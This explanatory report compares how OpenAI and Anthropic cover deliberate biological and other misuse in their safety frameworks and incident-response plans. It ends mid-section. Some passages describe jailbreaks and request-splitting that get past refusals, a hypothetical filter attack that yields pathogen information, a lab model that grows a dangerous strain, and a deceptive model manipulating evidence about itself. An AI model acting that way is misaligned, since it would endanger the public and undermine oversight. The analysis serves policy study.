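# How frontier AI developers cover deliberate misuse in their safety frameworks and incident-response plans

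## Misuse, accidents and the two kinds of plan

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of them publish a safety framework, a document that describes the severe risks the company tracks and what it will do about them. They also keep incident-response plans, procedures for detecting, ranking, containing and reporting harmful events. These plans must cover both misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and accidents, where nobody intends the harm.

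Published frameworks cover deliberate misuse, and biological weapons are among their central cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the developers' industry body, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one of three domains on which frameworks are converging. The Forum adds that the frameworks focus more on misuse than aviation risk management does, since aviation deals mostly with unintentional failure.

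Incident-response plans are much harder to judge because developers mostly do not publish them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* briefly outlines the company's plan and describes it as having "a broad scope". The plan would probably cover a biological attack prepared with ChatGPT, since it includes events that frontier safety laws require the company to report, but the wording that would settle this is not public.

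Still other rules apply to capabilities that a developer uses itself, such as automated AI research, in which AI systems develop further AI systems. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the recommendations on biological weapons concern people who use the product or steal the model, while those on automated research extend to the company's own staff and the models themselves.

### One pathogen, three cases

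Deliberate misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses a model to cause harm, against the developer's rules. For example, a man with a science degree and a grudge might use a model to work out why his cultures of a dangerous pathogen keep failing, so that he can grow and release it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) characterizes misuse as risk created by human intent, where the system may work exactly as designed.

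Suppose a vaccine laboratory works lawfully with the same pathogen. A technician asks a model how to confirm that a batch is no longer infectious. The model confidently gives a wrong answer, the technician relies on it, and a live sample leaves the building. This is an accident because nobody intended the harm.

The laboratory could also let a model order materials and run the equipment. The staff tell it to improve the yield of a harmless strain, but the dangerous strain would do better on the measure they chose, so the model grows that one instead. This is also an accident, because nobody intended it, but the cause is the model's actions rather than its advice. Researchers call it misalignment when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend.

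The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws the line in the same place. It puts cases like that of the man with the grudge under malicious use. A separate class of malfunctions runs from misleading advice to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. By contrast, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) classes an example much like the technician's, a user who relies on a model's wrong medical advice, as "misuse in a safety context". A company that used the word this way could truthfully claim to address misuse while doing nothing about people like the man with the grudge.

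Intentional and unintentional harm call for different remedies. For intentional harm, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists checks on who the customer is, disruption of malicious use and stronger security. For unintentional harm, it lists only better accountability and analysis of why the failure happened. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) separates attacks from failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. An attacker who meets a refusal will rephrase the request and try again, while a technician who makes a mistake is not trying to get round the safeguard. More accurate answers would prevent the technician's mistake but would help the attacker.

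### Where the classes blur

Intent sorts these cases neatly because each has a single cause. Other cases have several.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief who uses stolen weights to grow a pathogen commits deliberate misuse, but the developer's failure was in security, and banning an account won't stop him. Anthropic therefore treats theft of the weights alongside ordinary product use in its thresholds for biological weapons.

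A malicious insider, an employee or contractor with privileged access, also intends harm, but rules written for customers may barely apply to them. Anthropic points out that internal tools can be less restricted than the public product and that an insider might modify a model without permission. The controls it recommends for very advanced systems would apply to everyone, up to and including the chief executive. An insider could also deliberately train dangerous goals into a model. The resulting harm would look like misalignment to investigators, even though it began as misuse.

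Suppose a developer's testers reduce a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests so they can measure what it could do for an attacker, and the model then acts outside the test. By the definitions above, any resulting damage is an accident, because nobody meant to cause harm. But a plan written only for honest mistakes could easily miss this case, because the testers weakened the safeguard deliberately.

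### The framework: decisions before and during release

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) divides a framework into risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance, which covers the arrangements that hold a company to the other three. Work on a biological risk begins with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI model to cause which harm, and by what steps. Analysts can work back from a catastrophe to what the AI model would contribute, or forward from the AI model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. The threat model should be specific enough to distinguish, for example, moderately skilled people making a known chemical weapon from experts designing a new biological agent.

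The developer then tests the model for the abilities on which the threat model depends. OpenAI begins with proxy tests that it can run at scale. Some of these can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. To determine whether it has, the company also uses red-teaming by experts (who play the attacker), consultation and outside evaluations. It treats any single measurement as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find ways of getting more out of the model.

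Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the middle of OpenAI's three CBRN tiers if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. This kind of threshold is based on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available tools.

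Uplift depends on which tools a model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, compares them with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because if a company compared each new model with the latest rival product, every release might seem to add little risk while the total kept growing, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

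Tests often do not establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they were but could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

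Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm. They include refusals trained into the model, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), checks on who gets access, monitoring of use, and protection of the weights. A model over the threshold can still be released if the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough. The Frontier Model Forum calls this test an acceptable deployment threshold. If a model fails it, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures bring the risk down.

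The developer answers that question itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, normally after internal review. Bengio and colleagues find no established way for anyone else to validate such decisions before release. That seems a serious weakness, because the last step in the procedure is a judgement about acceptable risk.

### The incident-response plan: events

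An incident-response plan starts from an actual or suspected event. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for such plans, describes them as contingency plans for cases where risk management before release falls short. It borrows their structure from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, act, then recover and learn. The proposal covers dangerous behaviour by a model as well as dangerous use of it, so all three pathogen cases would fit.

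Detection comes first, and in OpenAI's outline the signal may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off the company's platform. Staff then triage the event, deciding whether it counts as a safety incident, how severe it is, and which teams need to know.

Containment means stopping the harm from spreading. O'Brien and colleagues set out a range of tools, from blocking particular users to limiting the number of requests, filtering the model's output, banning certain applications and shutting the model down completely. To illustrate the severe end of this range, they describe a hypothetical case in which users of a leaked model devise attacks on the filters of a more capable one, which begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the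 service open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone until it has retrained and tested its defences.

Investigators look for the incident's root cause, scope and impact, and their work may overlap with containment. Reporting is the last step in OpenAI's outline, when the company works out whether a law or voluntary commitment requires it to tell an outside authority. Laws differ on which events companies must report.

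Where EU rules apply, OpenAI commits to reassessing a model's risks if a serious incident materially undermines the company's reasons for accepting them. An incident can therefore reopen the release decision, which links the incident-response plan to the safety framework.

### Who can stop the harm

A developer can control outside users' access by refusing a request, filtering an answer, or slowing or closing an account, but it cannot control their intent. It usually cannot tell whether the person asking about a failed culture is the man with the grudge or a colleague of the technician. Bengio and colleagues report that users who mean harm can still sometimes get what they want by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Closing accounts does not help with the technician's error. The developer can make the model more accurate, but the laboratory has the last chance to catch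 the mistake.

Developers can also lose control over access to a model. Some release a model's weights openly, and nobody can recall them afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their proposal because a developer could not enforce the restrictions. Developers also lose control if the weights are stolen.

When a developer uses its own model, it decides who may run it, for what purpose, with which tools and on which network. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble from insiders, whether human or AI. Outside customers would be unlikely to accept that kind of supervision.

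Internal use is also hard to oversee, because the company that enforces the rules wants the research done and no outside user is there to complain. Anthropic adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, a deceptive model might manipulate the evidence about itself.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers' documents show what they promise. OpenAI's outline shows that the company has a triage procedure, but not how well it works. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* warns of "safety washing", in which companies claim that their frameworks are better than they are. Bengio and colleagues say there are gaps in the evidence on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments.

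Researchers can test how much a model helps people by giving it to one group, giving another group only ordinary tools, and comparing how far each gets. The result is specific to the people, tasks and model tested. These experiments don't measure how many people want to build a weapon or whether they could obtain the materials.

Developers who monitor deployed models can count only the misuse they detect. They may miss a user who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, so a low count can mean either that misuse is rare or that detection is poor.

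Case reports come closest to showing what people and models did, sometimes hour by hour. They are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, and the company whose model was involved often writes them.

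## What the safety frameworks say about misuse

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) post introducing version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic and OpenAI now both cover biological misuse at two levels. The lower level covers models that help people with modest training make a known weapon, and the higher level covers models that help capable people make a new one.

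The companies commit to different responses when a model reaches one of these levels. OpenAI commits to withholding the model, or to stopping its development, until the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had a similar commitment until February 2026. It now commits to specific protections and presents the standard it considers adequate as a recommendation for the whole industry.

### The texts in force

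Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Another revision may follow, because in November the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI works from two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), now in its second version, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework mainly to satisfy the law. It serves as both the framework that California requires and a public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

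Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near the top threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the framework's ratings on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

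OpenAI's two documents set very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. If the man with the grudge released his pathogen and killed two hundred people, the attack would meet the legal definition in the Frontier Governance Framework but fall well short of the company's own definition in the Preparedness Framework.

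Anthropic gives no general figure. It defines catastrophic risk as harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves other harms to its Usage Policy and other work. OpenAI likewise has safeguards against many harms below its framework's threshold. Using either company's models to plan the poisoning of one person would break its rules, but the frameworks focus on much larger harms.

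### Which misuse has a threshold

Anthropic has misuse thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI has them for cyberattacks too, and its legal framework adds manipulation.

| Framework and category | Actor assumed | Threshold | Safeguards it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | The model can significantly help them "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Existing protections or better: classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, security |
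| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them "create known biological or chemical threats" | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release |
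| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | The model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the whole production cycle with no human involved | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, cybersecurity, High | Not specified | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
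| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, cybersecurity, Critical | Anyone with a high-level goal, or nobody at all | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out novel attacks | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, CBRN | Novices at tier 2, experts at tier 3 | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical | Measures to suit the model; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
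| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, manipulation | People running influence campaigns | No tiers yet | Mainly monitoring after release |

Neither company focuses its biological thresholds on state actors. Anthropic explicitly mentions users backed by top-tier states only in a different threshold, for models that can automate research in key domains.

Neither OpenAI's legal framework nor its Preparedness Framework sets a clear threshold for a model that could help someone build a radiological device. The legal framework has a category for all four CBRN threats, but tier 2 covers only biological and chemical ones, and the examples at tier 3 are biological. The Preparedness Framework makes nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, meaning that OpenAI studies the risk but has not set a threshold for it. The company does train its models to refuse dangerous questions about building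 such weapons, and it tests whether they do.

The two companies differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them, so an Anthropic model could become much better at hacking without reaching any of the policy's misuse thresholds.

### Known weapons

A man with a grudge and only basic technical training fits the lower threshold at both Anthropic and OpenAI almost exactly. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI's "novice" is much the same person. Both companies ask whether a model could make up for the training he lacks.

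Anthropic's threshold requires a model to help people deploy a weapon as well as make or obtain it, and the weapon must have the potential for catastrophe. OpenAI's requires only help with creating a known threat. If both are read literally, a model that helped the man rescue his cultures but not release the pathogen could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

The gap probably matters little in practice, because both companies have applied safeguards when they could not rule out that models had crossed their thresholds. OpenAI also tests for more than its threshold requires. Its evaluations cover five stages of making a biological weapon, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses. The man's trouble with his cultures would come under magnification, the stage of growing enough of the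 pathogen.

His case also shows that OpenAI's tiers can be hard to tell apart. The company's examples for tier 1, the lowest, include a model that troubleshoots common failures without prompting and one that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. An example for tier 2 is a model whose detailed, expert-like advice makes troubleshooting accurate and successful. So a model that spots an ordinary mistake in the man's method might belong in either tier. Reviewers would have to decide based on how hard the same advice would be to find elsewhere, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that.

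Once a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders. It can argue that they are sufficient in several ways:

- The model refuses the man's requests, and he cannot find a jailbreak, a way of wording them that gets past the refusal.
- The model sometimes helps him, but monitoring catches him before he can do harm on an unacceptable scale.
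- Only people the company has reason to trust can use the model at all, and he isn't one of them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The framework requires the misuse safeguards only for external release. For a model rated High in biology that stays inside the company, it calls for security controls.

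Anthropic relies on a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it activated in May 2025. They include classifiers and rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers. The vaccine laboratory would be an obvious candidate for an exemption, since its staff have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger.

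In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers its ASL-3 security must withstand. It reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, is more likely to cause that than a theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. This is a sensible allocation of effort if the worry is many people with grudges, but it does less to stop a single well-placed person with one.

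### Novel weapons

Anthropic revised its upper threshold in May 2026. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to take a new chemical or biological agent from design to dissemination, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists. The weapon must be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. The revised threshold concerns the sort of team that Anthropic considers realistic, whereas one it added in March 2025 concerned state programmes with moderate resources.

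A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the highest-risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches this level if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. In this second case, the threat can be a known agent if the law regulates it.

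Both companies reserve their highest biological level for something like a man-made pandemic, but they measure different things. Anthropic considers whether a model can replace a specialist, and OpenAI considers what an expert can do with the model's help. A model that gave one of the world's best virologists a decisive idea but was of little use to anyone less gifted would meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, because the specialist would still be indispensable. A model that let a few recent PhDs manage without the virologist would clearly meet Anthropic's threshold. Whether it would meet OpenAI's depends on whether recent PhDs count as experts, a term OpenAI's threshold doesn't define. Anthropic's biological thresholds have no counterpart to full automation.

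The developers' responses differ more than their thresholds. Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. OpenAI will halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

A halt may be less strict than it sounds, judging by events in cybersecurity, where the same rule applies. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity and, in the same post, set out the safeguards the company required. GPT-6 Cyber followed two months later, also with a Critical rating. Because the rule stops work only until a standard exists, and OpenAI writes the standard, a halt over a biological threat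 could also be brief.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has paused internal training and held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Attacks and accidents in one category

The Preparedness Framework describes the risk at its lower biological threshold as terrorism by non-state actors. OpenAI's legal framework is broader because its CBRN category covers the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents". That appears to include the vaccine technician's mistake, provided the harm could be severe enough.

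The tiers beneath the category, however, rank a model only by what it could help someone create. A model's tier doesn't rise with the number of dangerous mistakes it makes, so a tier 1 model could still assure the technician that a live batch was dead. Accuracy raises a model's tier, since accurate expert-like advice is an example of tier 2. That makes sense for the man with the grudge, but it is backwards for the technician, because the less reliable model would rank as safer.

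The frameworks better cover the case of a laboratory that lets a model run its equipment. A model that can produce a regulated pathogen without human intervention reaches tier 3 whether or not anyone intends harm, so the threshold would prompt a closer look before a laboratory used such a model. Anthropic's biological thresholds cover only weapons, but its separate threshold for misaligned systems covers some harm from a model's own actions.

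The category includes accidents, but OpenAI sets thresholds only for capability. Someone who read only the definition would overestimate how far the framework deals with honest mistakes.

### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic has since given up a commitment that it restated in version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. It had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. If the safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next level, the company would pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces that commitment from the first version of the policy through version 2.2.

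Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has set out two responses to each threshold. The first is the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic hopes to advance by example and persuasion but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

For known weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for developers in general. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet this recommendation continuously, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. A man with a grudge would face much the same obstacles as before.

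For novel weapons, Anthropic's recommendation differs from its own plan. The company recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably, and security at roughly level 4 on the five-level scale of RAND, an American research institute. Its own plan calls for protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, whose deployment rules, by the company's account, are mainly about attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise. That wording allows for stronger protections, but Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet the recommendation for novel weapons, as it does for known ones.

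Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too.

In the policy, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons but not the one for automated research would therefore trigger neither promise. The definition also affects external review, which Anthropic must obtain for a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out significant information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

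That condition may soon matter less. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Even if a later model does, the promises to delay still depend on what Anthropic can establish about its competitors.

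Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must analyse the remaining risk from each threat and discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold and met the recommended standard. It also sets public goals, which it grades but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties that ran from April to September. This is real progress on biological misuse, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

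### The reason and the objection

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Biological misuse fits this argument quite well. If one model refuses the man with the grudge, he can try another, so his chances of success depend on the least protected model that is good enough for his purpose.

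Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would send a clear signal to governments and rivals, but biology was a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests alone cannot show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are released before the trials finish. Anthropic also found little interest in safety rules in the US federal government. And it doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone, citing RAND's view that level 5 security is "currently not possible".

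Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It rejected that option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy, and it deserves some credit for saying this openly.

Critics object that version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops what mattered most, the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included this change in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that included very aggressive filtering of biological content and the delay of a model called Mythos. The blogger thezvi, who recounts the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that such decisions cost Anthropic a great deal.

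Amodei's reply is fair but incomplete. The filtering is good evidence that Anthropic takes biological misuse seriously, and it is relevant to the protections the company still promises. But it doesn't address Calvin's complaint, which is about what happens when protections are inadequate.

Parts of Anthropic's own account also support the critics. Anthropic reports that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost and that some other companies then adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons, so a firm promise seems to have worked at that level as the company hoped. Its example of an impossible standard is level 5 security, but it recommends roughly level 4 for novel biological weapons. A company acting alone may be unable to reach level 4 either, but Anthropic would need to argue that separately.

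Another way to deal with reckless competitors is to keep the commitment but add an exception, as OpenAI did in 2025. If another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, so it could interpret the exception broadly, but outsiders would still know that it had used it.

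Anthropic's old policy specified when the company had to stop, while its current procedure is a check on how it decides to proceed. If comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, and the company must explain how the comparison affected its assessment.

Anthropic can pause without being obliged to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic had said that it would strongly consider pausing even where its promises to delay did not apply. But the policy has no rule for when such a pause must begin or how long it must last.

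## How developers decide which misuse to include

Developers deliberately keep the list of misuse in their safety frameworks short. They look for harms that would be very large, irreversible, and much harder to cause without advanced AI. OpenAI also considers whether it can test a model for the relevant ability, which is a large part of why its framework sets a threshold for biological weapons but not nuclear ones. The companies mostly choose these criteria themselves, though OpenAI has since brought back some of the risks it had removed, in a document it wrote to comply with the law.

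### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered persuasion and nuclear threats as well as biological ones. When the company rewrote the framework in April 2025, it published criteria for what belonged there, and the list changed. OpenAI now makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets all five:

- The risk is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
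- It is measurable, meaning that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe, meaning that at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it, on the scale of thousands of deaths.
- It is net new, meaning that people without frontier AI could not bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
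- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

OpenAI takes scale, cost and the attacker into account when deciding whether a harm is "net new", so the term covers more than it seems to. For example, if a man with a grudge could not have grown a dangerous pathogen in 2021, his growing one with a model's help would count as net new, even though a state laboratory could have done it then.

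OpenAI measures tracked capabilities for each release its framework covers, and prepares safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. It also created "Research Categories" for capabilities that do not meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

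### Three risks and five criteria

OpenAI hasn't published a score for each criterion. In the table below, "stated" marks a judgement the company makes or builds into its framework, and "inferred" marks one drawn from its reasons or from general knowledge.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Stated: a model could help a novice make a known agent | Inferred: doubtful, since a builder still needs fissile material | Inferred: a path from propaganda to mass violence exists, but it is long |
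| Measurable | Stated: tests cover five stages of making a weapon | Stated: not fully, because key knowledge is classified | Inferred: partly, since researchers can measure changed minds but not the damage that follows |
| Severe | Stated: a novel agent could cause millions of deaths | Inferred: yes | Inferred from OpenAI's wording: no |
| Net new | Stated: the lower threshold compares models with the tools of 2021 | Inferred: doubtful, since advice doesn't remove the physical barriers | Inferred: partly, since campaigns existed in 2021 but took more people and money |
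| Instantaneous or irremediable | Stated: society has few safeguards against a novel agent | Inferred: yes | Inferred: mostly no, since opponents can answer, though an election is hard to rerun |

Biological misuse meets every criterion in the table. Chemical weapons are in the same category, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the results as the indicator for both. A model's chemical rating therefore depends largely on how well it does on biological tests, so OpenAI applies the "measurable" criterion fairly loosely to chemical weapons.

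OpenAI points out that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The company concludes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The physical barriers also suggest that a model's advice would rarely determine whether a builder succeeds, although OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion.

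These reasons fit radiological weapons less well, because a device that only scatters radioactive material needs neither fissile material nor a working bomb design. OpenAI says its nuclear work informs its work on radiological weapons, and that it will put nuclear research first because nuclear weapons would probably do much more harm. Perhaps a radiological device would kill too few people to meet the severity criterion, but that is an inference.

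OpenAI says that its framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". This probably means that OpenAI doesn't consider them severe enough. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports another reason from an unnamed safety researcher outside the company, who said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion itself can be tested, since the same article mentions experiments in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, but it is hard to predict from such a result whether a campaign would cause a disaster.

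The table roughly matches what OpenAI did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made biological and chemical capabilities a Tracked Category, made nuclear and radiological ones a Research Category, and removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Deliberate political manipulation is still against the rules, but Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI said it would stop assessing models for it before release.

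### The case for keeping persuasion

OpenAI's five criteria can explain why persuasion is no longer a tracked capability, but not why it was left off the research list. That list is for capabilities that don't meet the criteria, such as nuclear weapons, which OpenAI kept studying under the framework.

OpenAI responds that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It cites its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, and says it continues to study how persuasive its models are. The blogger thezvi rejects this response in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In the first version of the framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if its content could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Thezvi argues that society could not cope with such a model, even with warning, and that a preparedness framework is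 supposed to track risks long before they become problems.

Thezvi is right that persuasion belonged on OpenAI's research list. OpenAI may not have been able to write a good threshold for persuasion in 2025, but listing it would have committed the company only to studying it and providing occasional summaries. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

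A broader concern is that companies will neglect risks they can't measure in favor of ones they can. A company tracks the risks it can test for, and it builds tests for the risks it already tracks, so a neglected risk tends to stay neglected. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. These closely match OpenAI's criteria, except that they leave out measurability.

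Developers can reasonably argue that a commitment tied to a capability threshold means little if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving persuasion out of its own policy in May 2025. It was consulting experts but did not think the capability was well enough understood to include in its commitments. This is a good reason to delay setting a threshold, but a company can do so and still keep the risk in its framework, as OpenAI does with its research list.

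### Risks that returned through the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers all four CBRN threats and "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. This category includes much of what the company had removed from its own framework thirteen months earlier.

OpenAI now legally has to describe how it identifies and assesses these risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and document why. These duties would still apply if OpenAI rewrote its five criteria.

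The legal framework lists more risks than the Preparedness Framework but has no better way to measure the added ones. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It still thinks monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before release. The new document repeats the 2025 passage on nuclear weapons, about fissile material and classified knowledge, almost word for word, and its upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

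Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the EU's draft code of practice had turned mandatory testing for disinformation into something developers could merely consider.

### How a threat model narrows the scope

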